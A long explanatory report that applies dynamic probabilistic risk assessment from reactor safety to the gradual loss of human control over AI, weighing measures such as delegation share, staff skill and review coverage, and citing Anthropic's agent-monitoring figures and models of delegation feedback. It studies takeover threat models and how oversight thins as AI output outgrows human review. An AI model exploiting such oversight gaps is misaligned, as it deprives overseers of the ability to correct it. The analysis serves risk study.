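# Dynamic probabilistic risk assessment and the gradual loss of human control over AI

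## Event trees and the gradual loss of human control

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a structured estimate of what can go wrong in a system, how likely it is and how bad it would be. American engineers first applied it in full to nuclear power plants in the 1970s, using techniques from defence and aerospace. Dynamic PRA is a later family of methods that model the system over time, so the order and timing of events can change the outcome.

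Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over their economies, cultures and governments step by step, as AI systems take over work and decisions, with no sudden takeover. It developed separately from dynamic probabilistic risk assessment, a method used to estimate the chance of a reactor meltdown. Combining the two means asking whether the method can be useful for studying a slow loss of human control, and whether human control can be modeled like the water level in a reactor, as a quantity that falls and triggers responses when it crosses thresholds.

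### Three questions about risk

The usual definition of risk in this field goes back to Kaplan and Garrick, who in 1981 split the question "What is the risk?" into three: what can go wrong, how likely is that, and what are the consequences if it happens? In the National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* the definition appears as a set of triplets:

$$R = \{(S_i, L_i, X_i)\}_c$$

Here $S_i$ is a scenario, $L_i$ its likelihood and $X_i$ its consequences, and the subscript $c$ marks the set as complete. A finished PRA is in effect a table with one scenario per row. The list of scenarios matters at least as much as the likelihoods, which get most of the attention, because the total risk leaves out any omitted scenario.

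### A broken pipe and the safeguards after it

The method took its modern form in the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the project, which took three years, 60 people and about four million dollars. His team had to estimate the risk without counting past accidents, because none of the roughly 50 commercial plants of the relevant type then running in the United States had yet released significant radioactivity in an accident.

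The team's main tool was the event tree, a diagram that starts from one event, called the initiating event, and branches on whether each safeguard works or fails. The example in the NRC's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), an appendix to the study, is a break in a pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor. The water is under very high pressure, so part of it flashes to steam and blows out through the hole. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, which will melt unless other cooling arrives soon.

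Five functions then stand between the break and a release of radioactivity. The reactor must shut down, emergency cooling must reach the core, other systems must take radioactivity and then heat out of the containment building, and the building itself must hold. The analyst writes these from left to right and draws an upper branch for success and a lower one for failure under each. Five two-way branchings give 32 paths, and every path is an accident sequence. The frequency of a path is

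$$f(\text{path}) = f(\text{initiating event}) \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_5$$

where each $p_k$ is the probability of the branch taken at safeguard $k$, given the branches before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of operation and that emergency cooling fails once in 100 demands. A break followed by failed cooling then happens about once in a million years.

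The figure of one in 100 usually comes from a fault tree, which runs in the opposite direction. It begins with a failure, such as "emergency cooling does not start", and works back to the causes through logical AND and OR gates. If either of two pumps is enough for cooling, it fails only when both pumps fail. Two pumps that each fail once in 100 demands will fail together once in 10,000, provided their failures are independent. If both depend on one power supply that fails once in 1,000 demands, the chance of losing both is about eleven times as high. The 1975 team found such links in real plants. In the pressurized-water reactor, three separate safety systems drew on the same storage tank, so a fault in the tank could disable all three.

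The team added up the sequences and estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The study met harsh criticism. According to the NRC's history of the project, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the Commission disavowed the executive summary, and the work seemed headed for irrelevance until a major reactor accident revived interest in it.

In the appendix, the team split emergency cooling into an early injection phase and a later recirculation phase, because the demands on the system change so much over time. It then cut the new tree from 32 paths to 12 by removing the impossible ones, and warned that each remaining path might still stand for several different accidents, depending on when the failures happened. Written descriptions beside the tree had to supply that information.

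Event trees were adapted from the decision trees used in business analysis. The team dropped the word "decision" because reactor safety systems are largely automatic, so few decisions follow a pipe break. A gradual loss of human control, however, would consist almost entirely of decisions.

### Chance and missing knowledge

A probability in a PRA can express uncertainty from chance, which engineers call aleatory, or uncertainty from lack of knowledge, which they call epistemic. Someone who knows that a die is fair still cannot predict which face will come up, however much they study it. Someone who suspects that the die is loaded is also uncertain about its odds, but a few hundred throws would mostly resolve that. Similarly, whether a given pipe breaks this year is a matter of chance, but the analyst also does not know whether such pipes break once in 1,000 years or once in 100,000.

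The Reactor Safety Study's data on pipe failures were too imprecise to distinguish one location from another, so the team assigned a single probability with a wide error band. For the accident probabilities as a whole, it gave an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction. Modern assessments formally assess uncertainty. The NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project* lists a fourth question alongside the original three, asking how confident the analysts are in their answers.

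The line between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is often hard to draw, but it matters a good deal for slow social change. A ten per cent probability that people permanently lose control of some institution might mean that one in ten similar institutions would go that way by chance. It might also mean that the way the institution works has already nearly settled the outcome, and that the analyst gives ten per cent credence to the bad one. In the second case, better evidence could move the figure almost to zero or almost to one. Most of the uncertainty about gradual disempowerment is epistemic, because society as a whole is a single case, still in progress, but readers can't tell this from a model that reports one blended number.

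### A loss of control in which nothing breaks

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) asks why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people deliberately influence them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The other is that these systems depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, armies need soldiers, and governments need taxpayers and officials, so all of them have to keep enough people alive, able and reasonably willing. Nobody has ever seen a society without this dependence, so it is hard to judge how much it matters. The paper's central claim is that AI can remove it.

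In the economy, they note, about 60 per cent of American output has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. Workers spend their wages, and firms learn from those purchases what people want. If AI does the work, people lose their wages and, without large redistribution, firms lose that information. Competition also weakens human control, since firms that insist on close human oversight lose ground to firms that do not. In their illustrative model, which draws on simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first and collapse only later, though before automation is complete, so an observer who tracked wages alone would see no warning until quite late.

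The argument about culture is that ideas have always needed human hosts, so a belief that ruined the community holding it tended to disappear along with that community. This limit on harm weakens once AI systems can create, select and pass on cultural material. The argument about states is that they depend on taxes and on people who carry out orders and can refuse them. Its best historical parallel is the rentier state, a country that lives on oil or similar revenue and so has less need to answer to its citizens. The parallel supports the direction of the effect but is only weak evidence about the end point, because oil states still depend on human soldiers and clerks.

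Losses of human influence in one area can cause losses in others. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. Remedies can also backfire. If a government taxes AI profits to support people who have lost their wages, those people are better off, but they depend on a state that no longer relies on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as moving the burden from the economy to the state. People might end up comfortable but without influence or, in a worse case, unable to secure land, energy and food in an economy that no longer needs them.

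The obvious objection is that these systems check one another, and that people would notice and act. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the links between systems operate whether or not they serve human interests. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money to bend both policy and public attitudes for decades. But the same links can help repair damage as easily as spread it. A government that still answers to voters can restrain firms through the same channels that firms use to influence governments. The pessimistic conclusion therefore needs a further premise, which the paper includes, that the incentive to hand things over to AI acts on every system at about the same time. Even then, the outcome depends on whether control erodes faster than people can restore it. The paper doesn't estimate these rates, and the need to compare them is the best reason for trying to build a quantitative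 model.

### Two pictures of catastrophe, and the missing first event

Most writing on existential risk from AI assumes a sudden disaster. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions wear down a society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In her illustration, set in 2040, manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, unemployment and lost rights have weakened institutions for years when an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, disinformation prevents a common response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. She sketches the path over time as a zigzag, with partial recoveries along a worsening trend.

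Unlike gradual disempowerment, her account still ends in a sudden catastrophe. This matters to a risk analyst, who could take the grid attack as the initiating event and draw an event tree from it. The tree would be poor, because the chance that each safeguard holds would depend on years of earlier erosion that the tree leaves out. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that needs no trigger. They hold that humans can gradually lose influence without any single transformative advance in AI, even while every AI system does what its operators specified.

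An initiating event must be distinct enough for someone to count how often it happens. The system should be running normally before it, and the safeguards should come into play after it. A burst pipe meets all of these conditions. When a public office lets software draft its decisions, then lets staff approve them in batches, then stops filling the posts of those who could have written them unaided, no single step stands out as the accident. The analyst could choose any of them as the start of an event tree. Fault trees have a similar difficulty, since they work back from a failure and here every component may be working as designed. A later section covers what an analyst loses by picking a first event anyway.

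### Why people turn to dynamic methods

Nuclear and chemical engineers had met a milder form of this problem by the late 1970s. For example, a controller might open a tank's drain when the water is high and close it when the water is low. If the drain sticks shut, the tank may overflow in minutes or in hours, depending on the water level and how fast water is coming in, so an operator may or may not have time to act. A fixed event tree has a branch for the drain sticking but doesn't represent the water level. The problem is worst in systems with feedback loops, several ways of failing, or people and software acting on the same process. In these systems, the estimated frequency of an accident can change markedly with the exact timing of a failure.

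Dynamic PRA adds the missing quantity to the model as a state variable, which describes the system's condition at a given moment, as a water level does. The methods track this variable over time together with failures and human actions. In some versions, a program grows the event tree as simulated time passes. Others divide the variable's range into intervals and calculate the chance of moving from one to another. These methods need far more computation than a fixed tree and their results are harder to explain, which is partly why practitioners have kept using fixed trees for so long. Specialists at a 1992 NATO workshop on the subject reached no strong consensus on exactly when the dynamic methods are worth using.

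Dynamic methods are attractive for studying gradual disempowerment because the hypothesis is about drift and feedback, and a method that follows a falling quantity needs only a starting value, not a dramatic first event. Kasirzadeh sees developing and validating dynamic models of these shifting feedbacks as a major challenge, and recommends simulation as a next step. The weakness is that the equations for water in a tank are well established, but nobody has comparable equations for an institution's control over its own decisions.

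A limited search, as of October 2026, found no published dynamic event tree or Markov model of gradual disempowerment, but it was too narrow to rule one out. (In a Markov model, the chance of the next move depends only on the present state.) The closest work, such as the framework in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) and the research agenda in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), covers AI risk more broadly, and the agenda expressly leaves out labour displacement. Some numerical estimates for the slow path do exist. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated an additional 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes control of the Earth to AI in a way that ends in extinction. That is one person's judgment, with no published model behind it.

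The following sections therefore combine techniques from nuclear engineering with a causal story from the literature on AI risk. No one has tested this combination. Neither source specifies which quantity the model should track. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several indicators of human influence, but they list the thresholds beyond which that influence is critically compromised among the open research questions.

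## Choosing a measure of human control

Anyone modeling how an agency or a society loses control to AI must first choose a quantity to measure, whereas an engineer modeling a tank can start with the water level. The rest of the model depends on this choice, because the thresholds, the speed of decline and the chance of recovery all refer to that quantity.

### What the number has to do

A water level meets four requirements so easily that engineers rarely spell them out. Candidates for human control often fail at least one.

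A measure of human control needs a unit so that two people who count the same thing get the same answer. A value of 0.7 means nothing without one. The unit could be a share of cases or a pass rate on a test.

A measure of human control must be able to rise as well as fall. The total number of decisions that an office has ever handed to AI can only grow, so a model that tracks this total can't represent a new law or a retraining programme that gives people some control back. Given enough time, such a model would predict that a loss of control is certain, purely because of how the analyst counts.

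A measure of human control must be something people can observe more than once and before the outcome. Managers might most want to know whether staff could take over in an emergency, but they could find out only in an emergency or a very realistic drill.

Finally, together with the model's other state variables, the number must hold everything that helps to predict the next step. If $x_t$ is the full list of state variables at time $t$, then

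$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, x_{t-1}, x_{t-2}, \dots) = P(x_{t+1} \mid x_t)$$

The present state must include enough information that knowing the past would not improve the analyst's predictions. A model of the tank with the sticking drain must therefore include the drain's position as well as the water level.

Suppose the staff in each of two offices can properly check 40 per cent of the AI's decisions. In one office the caseload has just doubled, and in the other the experienced staff have retired. A few months of hiring may fix the overloaded office, while the other may need years to rebuild its expertise. The percentage alone doesn't capture this difference, so the model also needs a variable for staff skill.

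### Why a ranking has no average and no speed

Many published measures sort cases into ordered levels. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) rated the potential of chatbot conversations to disempower the user as none, mild, moderate or severe. This scale is ordinal, so it ranks the levels but does not establish whether the step from mild to moderate is as large as the step from moderate to severe.

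An average depends on the distances between rating levels. Suppose one pair of conversations is rated "none" and "severe", and both conversations in another pair are rated "moderate". If an analyst codes the levels as 0, 1, 2 and 3, the pairs average 1.5 and 2, so the moderate pair looks worse. If the analyst codes them as 0, 1, 2 and 10, the averages are 5 and 2, so the mixed pair looks worse. Both codings preserve the order of the levels, so the ratings alone don't determine which pair is worse.

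Speed also depends on the coding. A person who goes from mild to moderate in one year and from moderate to severe in the next moves at the same speed in both years under the first coding, but eight times as fast in the second year under the other. Drift is the speed at which a state variable changes between discrete events, so an ordinal scale can't measure it.

With ordered levels, analysts can still calculate the share of cases at or above a given level. This share is a quantity with a unit, but it depends on the cutoff they choose. They can also treat each level as a state in a Markov model and estimate the probability of moving from one to another, which doesn't require distances between levels.

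### Counting the work that people hand over

The share of tasks that people delegate to AI is the easiest candidate to find data on. It can be expressed as a percentage, and it can fall as well as rise. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that people on Claude.ai, the chat service of the AI company Anthropic, had shifted back since August 2025 from delegating whole tasks to working on them with the chatbot. But the share varies widely with how people access the AI. In a report of September 2025, Anthropic found that 77 per cent of business uses through its programming interface followed patterns of full automation, against about 50 per cent on Claude.ai.

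Figures for Anthropic's own work vary just as widely, depending on what is counted. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Claude models wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that by August, the AI agents that employees directed interactively were working six times as many hours as the employees. The company's R&D Automation Index is 26 per cent.

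Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. In August 2026 Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Over 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none was at AL5.

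EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) repeated these figures in mid-October, when they were still current. In early November, one of Anthropic's founders promised a new analysis of the company's pace within weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), described how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records of July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then researched how much of each kind of task AI was doing, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

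Because Claude graded Claude, the grader may share the blind spots of the model it graded, and an outsider can't tell which way that pushes the result. Campbell reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) that Anthropic thinks other laboratories could reproduce the index with third-party validation.

In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside review of Anthropic's progress. It found that the company's researchers use the models mainly as assistants, not as replacements, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. That fits an index on which about three quarters of the work falls short of "leads", but it is only a loose check. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful.

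The two published readings also can't establish how fast the share is growing, because they fit both a straight line and an exponential curve. If the share keeps rising by 25 points every six months, Claude will lead all of the work by about February 2028. If it instead keeps multiplying by 26 every six months, Claude would lead all of it by November 2026.

The larger difficulty is that delegation and control are different. A human supervises at AL4 by definition, but that person might not notice a mistake or have time to correct it. People delegate work to accountants and surgeons and can still change the instructions or go elsewhere. Delegation may well cause a loss of control, so a model should probably include it as a factor that affects the measure of control. The section on modelling change over time covers equations that link delegation to skill.

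### Skill and reliance

People's ability to do the work without AI comes closer to what a modeller wants. A modeller could measure it by the pass rate on a set of cases that staff handle alone, and training can raise it. It is hard to observe, because someone has to take the AI away for a while and accept slower work.

Organisations may fall back on indirect signs of human skill, such as junior hiring. Business Today reported that Anthropic's junior technical hiring dropped from 27 to 9 per cent. Fewer juniors now could mean fewer experienced reviewers in ten years, but hiring also depends on budgets and fashions, so the figure is weak evidence about skill.

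Losing a skill also does not always mean losing control. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who can no longer navigate by the stars are no less able to go where they want if they have satellite navigation. The skill that matters here is the narrower ability to tell a bad decision from a good one without asking the system that made it.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models reliance instead. His variable $\varepsilon_t$ is the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows an AI's advice, and it changes from one round to the next by the rule

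$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

Here $\delta$ is the rate at which reliance fades with disuse, and $\eta$ is how strongly the latest message encourages reliance. With $\varepsilon_t = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.2$, reliance rises from 0.5 to 0.55. If the latest message does not encourage reliance, so that $\eta = 0$, reliance falls from 0.5 to 0.45.

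In theory, this is a proper state variable. It has a unit and can rise or fall, and the rule uses only its present value and the current message. Measuring it would be hard, because when advice matches what the person would have done anyway, an observer can't tell whether they followed it. Oberman concedes that a single number combines several kinds of compliance. He also compares people with their original unaided selves, although unaided ability declines without use.

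### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues made a rare attempt to measure disempowerment in ordinary chatbot use. They took 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a more capable one rated the rest.

The ratings cover three risks: a conversation might distort the user's beliefs, as when the chatbot confirms a delusion; the user might hand over moral judgements to the chatbot; or the user might let it make personal decisions and write personal messages. The researchers call this disempowerment *potential* because a transcript seldom shows what the user values or did next. They separately rated factors that might make harm more likely, such as emotional vulnerability.

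Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe vulnerability appeared in about one in 300. Signs that the harm had happened were rarer. Signs of distorted beliefs, such as acting on a false belief, appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs of actions at odds with the user's own values, such as voicing regret, appeared in 0.018 per cent. The researchers regard these two rates as lower bounds, since few people go back to tell a chatbot that they regret taking its advice.

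Over 95 per cent of the rating model's ratings fell within one level of the human rating. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would fail it only on the severe cases, which matter most here.

The share of conversations at the severe level does reasonably well as a state variable on unit and observation, and it can rise or fall. But it is a poor measure of human control over an institution, because Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by what happens to the user rather than what the user could do. Someone who submits a public comment badly written by an AI has failed to express their view, though they could write their own comment the next week.

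The rate also depends on the mix of conversations. About 8 per cent of those on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1 per cent in software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. If many more programmers joined, the overall rate would fall even if no one else's conversations changed.

In conversations on which users had left feedback, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This trend calls for the same caution, because the researchers note that the kind of people who leave feedback may have changed. They also found that users approved of conversations with this potential more often than average, so an organisation couldn't rely on satisfaction surveys to detect the problem.

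### The power to overturn a decision

Control over an institution seems to depend most directly on whether people can review and reverse the AI's decisions. In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, Shu and Wei (2026) define $\phi_i(t)$ for each decision-maker $i$, human or machine, as the fraction of its decisions that may change the system "without substantive external reversal". An AI that only advises has a $\phi$ of 0, and one whose every decision stands has a $\phi$ of 1. Subtracting $\phi$ from 1 gives the share of decisions that someone else can still reverse.

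The difficulty lies in the word "substantive". If an office requires a signature on every decision but gives the signer 40 seconds for each, the signer has full formal authority but little real control. Staff need time and knowledge as well as permission, and they can run out of time long before they lose any knowledge. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that by June 2026 human code review had become the constraint inside Anthropic as Claude produced more code. If staff can check 1,000 decisions a month and the AI's output grows from 1,000 to 2,500, the share they can check falls to 40 per cent with no change in their skill.

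Review coverage as a measure of human control depends on whether automated review counts, as Anthropic's oversight of its own agents shows. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an automated monitor checks every agent action before it takes effect, and in August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most urgent reach a human. Review therefore covers 100 per cent of actions if automated checks count, but only about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts if a person must do the reviewing. The latter figure understates human involvement, because engineers also direct and check the agents' work as they go.

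The rate at which reviewers reverse decisions is an ambiguous measure of human control, though most offices already record it. If a benefits office overturns 2 per cent of an AI's decisions, the AI may be right 98 per cent of the time, or the staff may have stopped reading them carefully. A measure of control has to record whether reviewers *could* overturn a decision if it were wrong.

A share also hides volume. Shu and Wei give the chance of at least one irreversible harm in $N$ independent actions, each with probability $p$, as

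$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

Suppose staff can overturn 80 per cent of decisions, and each of the others has a one in 10,000 chance of causing irreversible harm. With 10,000 cases a year, staff can't overturn 2,000 decisions, and the chance of at least one such harm is 18 per cent. With 100,000 cases it is 86 per cent, although staff can still overturn the same share. Shu and Wei address this by weighting decisions by their rate, impact and reach. The weighting makes sense, but nobody has a unit of impact that covers both a late payment and a wrongful eviction.

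### Control of what, and by whom

All of these candidate measures treat control as control over what an AI system does. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) reject this definition in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which doesn't require anyone to control the AI itself. They give the example of a farmer who cannot cook and so goes hungry despite a great harvest.

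On this account, control requires the ability to set and change goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to deal with disturbances; and parts whose goals agree with those of the whole. Control also comes in degrees and is relative. One group can gain it while another loses it, and someone can lose it over small matters while keeping it over large ones.

Any measure based on case review faces a serious challenge. An agency could check no individual decisions and still be in control, as long as it sets the aims, learns from appeals when results go wrong, and can change or replace the system. Its staff could also be free to overturn every decision and still fail to get money to the people who need it.

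Case review is a narrower measure than the share of goals the agency achieves, but it tracks an ability to make things turn out differently. The share of goals achieved could be high because the AI's goals happen to match the agency's, and it would then stay high even as staff lost all power to change course. Oberman requires a measure of power to track steering rather than luck, which rules out goal achievement on its own.

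Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, represent human agency at the scale of civilisation as a function $H(t)$ that ranges from 0, where people have no meaningful influence, to 1, where their influence is strong. They call this interval "an orientation, not a calibrated scale". They also compare AI capability with society's capacity to monitor, constrain and interrupt AI, and acknowledge that neither has an agreed single-number measure.

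Without calibration, a scale from 0 to 1 is only ordinal. If 0.8 and 0.6 mean only that the first is higher, we could square both and get 0.64 and 0.36. The order would stay the same, but the gap would grow from 0.20 to 0.28, and every estimate of drift would change with it. The numbers need to be tied to something people can count, which Sienicki and Sienicki leave to whoever applies the idea. They also leave open how influence is divided among people. A value of 0.5 might mean that everyone has half their former influence, or that half the population has none.

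### One variable or several

A single number probably can't measure human control without losing information. Oberman gives the example of a wealthy person who can't leave home and a poor person who can travel freely. Each can do things the other can't, so neither is more powerful in every respect. Ranking them requires an extra input, such as a judgement about which abilities matter more.

Combining several measures into one index involves a judgement about whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another, and the formula hides that judgement. Suppose reviewers score 0.9 for authority, 0.9 for time and 0.2 for skill. The average is 0.67, which suggests adequate control, but the product is 0.16, which is close to a loss of control. Ample authority can make up for missing skill in the average but not in the product. The product seems more accurate for case review, since a reviewer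 who can't recognise an error gains little from permission to correct it.

Across a society, measures of human control can move in opposite directions. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but lose influence. Labour's share of national income drifts towards zero, while household consumption may keep rising. A model that tracked only consumption would then show steady improvement and miss the loss of influence.

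The alternative is to track several variables separately, as Sienicki and Sienicki do when they describe a civilisation by its biological survival, its capacity to function and its human agency, which need not share a scale. This avoids implying that the variables can be combined into one number, and it captures more of the information that helps to predict the next step. But it also needs more data, and the computation grows very quickly with each added variable, as the section on Markov models explains. A reasonable compromise is to start with one variable that has a clear unit, and to add another only when cases with the same value turn out to develop differently.

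### The agency example

The rest of the report uses one example, in which a public agency hands its case decisions to an AI system. Let $h$ be the share of cases in which staff can review the AI's decision and overturn it on their own judgement. All the numbers in the example are invented.

| Feature | Invented value |
|---|---|
| $h$ at the start | 0.80 |
| Decline | 0.10 a year |
| Reviews of the arrangement | when $h$ falls to 0.60 and to 0.40 |
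| Chance that a review restores $h$ to 0.80 | equal to $h$ at the time of the review |
| Control counts as lost | when $h$ reaches 0.20 |

The values 0.60 and 0.40 are setpoints, so reaching either one triggers an action. A successful review returns $h$ to 0.80, where the decline starts again, while an unsuccessful one leaves $h$ falling at the same rate. If no review succeeds, the agency reaches 0.60 after two years, 0.40 after four and 0.20 after six.

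The chance that a review succeeds equals $h$ because a review needs people who still understand the cases. The fewer decisions the staff can judge for themselves, the less likely they are to see what has gone wrong and repair it. The chance of success could instead rise as $h$ falls, since an agency in obvious trouble may get more money and attention than one in mild decline. The example leaves this out for simplicity.

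The variable $h$ is measured as a share of cases, and it can rise. The agency could estimate it by slipping deliberately wrong AI decisions into the normal workload and counting how many the staff catch and overturn. If the true share is 0.60 and the agency plants 100 wrong decisions, the estimate will fall between about 0.50 and 0.70 nineteen times in twenty. If $h$ declines by 0.10 a year, the review due at 0.60 could easily come a year early or a year late. Planting 400 would halve the error, but more wrong decisions could reach the public unless the agency caught the ones staff missed.

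In the example, $h$ is enough to predict each next step only because the rules use no other variable. In a real agency, the overloaded office and the office that had lost its experienced staff could both have $h = 0.40$ and recover at quite different speeds.

Even within the example, the level of $h$ can be a poor guide to the agency's prospects. No review follows the one at 0.40, so once that review fails, loss of control is certain, even though staff can still overturn the AI in nearly four cases out of ten.

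## Modelling how control changes over time

Once an analyst has chosen a measure of human control, the model needs a rule for how that measure changes over time, called a law of motion. In a reactor model, the rule comes from thermal hydraulics, the physics of how water and heat move through the plant. It predicts the water level a moment later from the current level and the state of the pumps and valves. Several papers from 2026 propose laws of motion for human control, but none is well tested.

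### Constant drift and feedback

The agency example uses the simplest law of motion, a constant drift:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -0.10$$

The left side is the yearly change in $h$, the share of cases in which staff can overturn the AI. The share falls at the same rate whether the staff are well practised or have nearly lost the skill.

The rate of a real decline would probably depend on how much has already been lost. Staff who review fewer cases get less practice, so the decline might speed up as $h$ falls. A drift proportional to the share already lost, $1-h$, represents this. The decline might instead slow down if staff lose the unusual cases first and keep the familiar ones for a long time, which a drift proportional to $h$ represents.

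Suppose all three versions start at 0.80 and lose 0.10 in the first year. The accelerating decline reaches 0.20 after 3.4 years, the constant one after 6 and the slowing one after 10.4. An agency with one year of data couldn't tell which decline it faced.

In all three versions, $h$ can only go down unless a review intervenes. A model that explains why some people keep a skill while others lose it needs a second variable.

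### Skill and delegation together

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who faces many similar tasks and may do each one alone or give it to an AI. The first variable, $\theta$, is the person's skill at working alone, from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible performance. The second, $p$, is the share of tasks the person delegates. The AI has a fixed skill $\theta_a$ on the same scale. The equations are

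$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \theta(1-\theta)\big[(1-p)(1-\theta) - \Delta\, p\,\theta\big]$$

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \kappa\, p(1-p)\big[(1-\theta)^2 - (1-\theta_a)^2\big]$$

In the first equation, $(1-p)(1-\theta)$ represents learning. People practise only on the tasks they keep, and they learn from their errors, so they gain more when they are less skilled. The term $\Delta\, p\,\theta$ represents forgetting, which increases with the share of tasks delegated, $p$, and with current skill, $\theta$. The constant $\Delta$ sets the strength of forgetting relative to learning.

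The second equation compares the person's expected loss on a task, $(1-\theta)^2$, with the AI's, $(1-\theta_a)^2$. Delegation grows when the AI's loss is smaller, which makes the bracket positive, and shrinks when the person's loss is smaller. The constant $\kappa$ sets how quickly habits respond.

The factors $\theta(1-\theta)$ and $p(1-p)$ keep both variables between 0 and 1 and slow their change near those limits. Huang and Vishnoi present the factor on skill as a mathematical choice and do not claim that people learn in exactly this way.

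Suppose first that a rule fixes delegation at some value $p_0$. Only the first equation then matters. Its bracket is positive when skill is low and negative when skill is high, so skill always moves towards the one value at which learning and forgetting balance:

$$\theta^{\infty} = \frac{1-p_0}{1-p_0+\Delta p_0}$$

With $\Delta = 2$, a person who always delegates a third of the work ends at a skill of 0.5, and one who delegates a tenth ends at 0.82. The starting skill does not affect these values. If the delegation rule later changes back, skill recovers, so this version has no point of no return.

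When delegation responds to results, the two equations form a feedback loop. Someone less skilled than the AI delegates more, practises less, falls further behind and delegates still more, while someone more skilled delegates less and improves. Huang and Vishnoi prove that almost every starting point leads either to full skill with no delegation or to no skill with full delegation.

Between them lies a single point where both equations stand still. Delegation stops changing only when the person is exactly as skilled as the AI, so $\theta = \theta_a$. Putting that into the learning equation gives

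$$p = \frac{1-\theta_a}{1-\theta_a+\Delta\theta_a}$$

For an AI skill of 0.5 and a decay strength of 2, this is $0.5/(0.5+1)$, or one third. Mathematicians call such a point a saddle because it resembles a mountain pass. A ball placed exactly on the ridge rolls down to the pass and stops, but a ball placed slightly to either side rolls into the valley on that side.

### A point of no return that is a curve

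The ridge in this model is a curve that runs from no skill and no delegation, through the saddle, to full skill and full delegation. A system that starts above the curve, with more delegation for the same skill, ends in the low-skill outcome, while one that starts below it ends in the high-skill outcome. Each region is a basin of attraction, a set of states that all lead to the same outcome.

A setpoint on one variable can't follow a curve that depends on both delegation and skill. The table below compares a delegation setpoint of one third and a skill setpoint of 0.5 with the outcomes from four starting points. The two setpoints are the coordinates of the saddle. The outcomes come from solving the equations numerically with $\kappa = 3$, Huang and Vishnoi's default speed.

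| Starting skill | Starting delegation | Verdict of the delegation setpoint | Verdict of the skill setpoint | Outcome in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | safe | lost | skill lost |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | lost | safe | skill regained |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | safe | lost | skill regained |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | lost | safe | skill lost |

The delegation setpoint misclassifies the first two cases, and the skill setpoint misclassifies the last two. The trend in skill doesn't help either, because skill rises from 0.40 to about 0.43 in the first case before it collapses, and falls from 0.60 to about 0.54 in the second before it recovers.

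A setpoint that combines the variables would work better. Near the saddle the curve is almost straight, with a slope of about 0.96, so a person is in trouble roughly when delegation exceeds skill minus one sixth. This rule classifies all four cases correctly, but it requires regular measurements of both variables and holds for only one level of AI skill.

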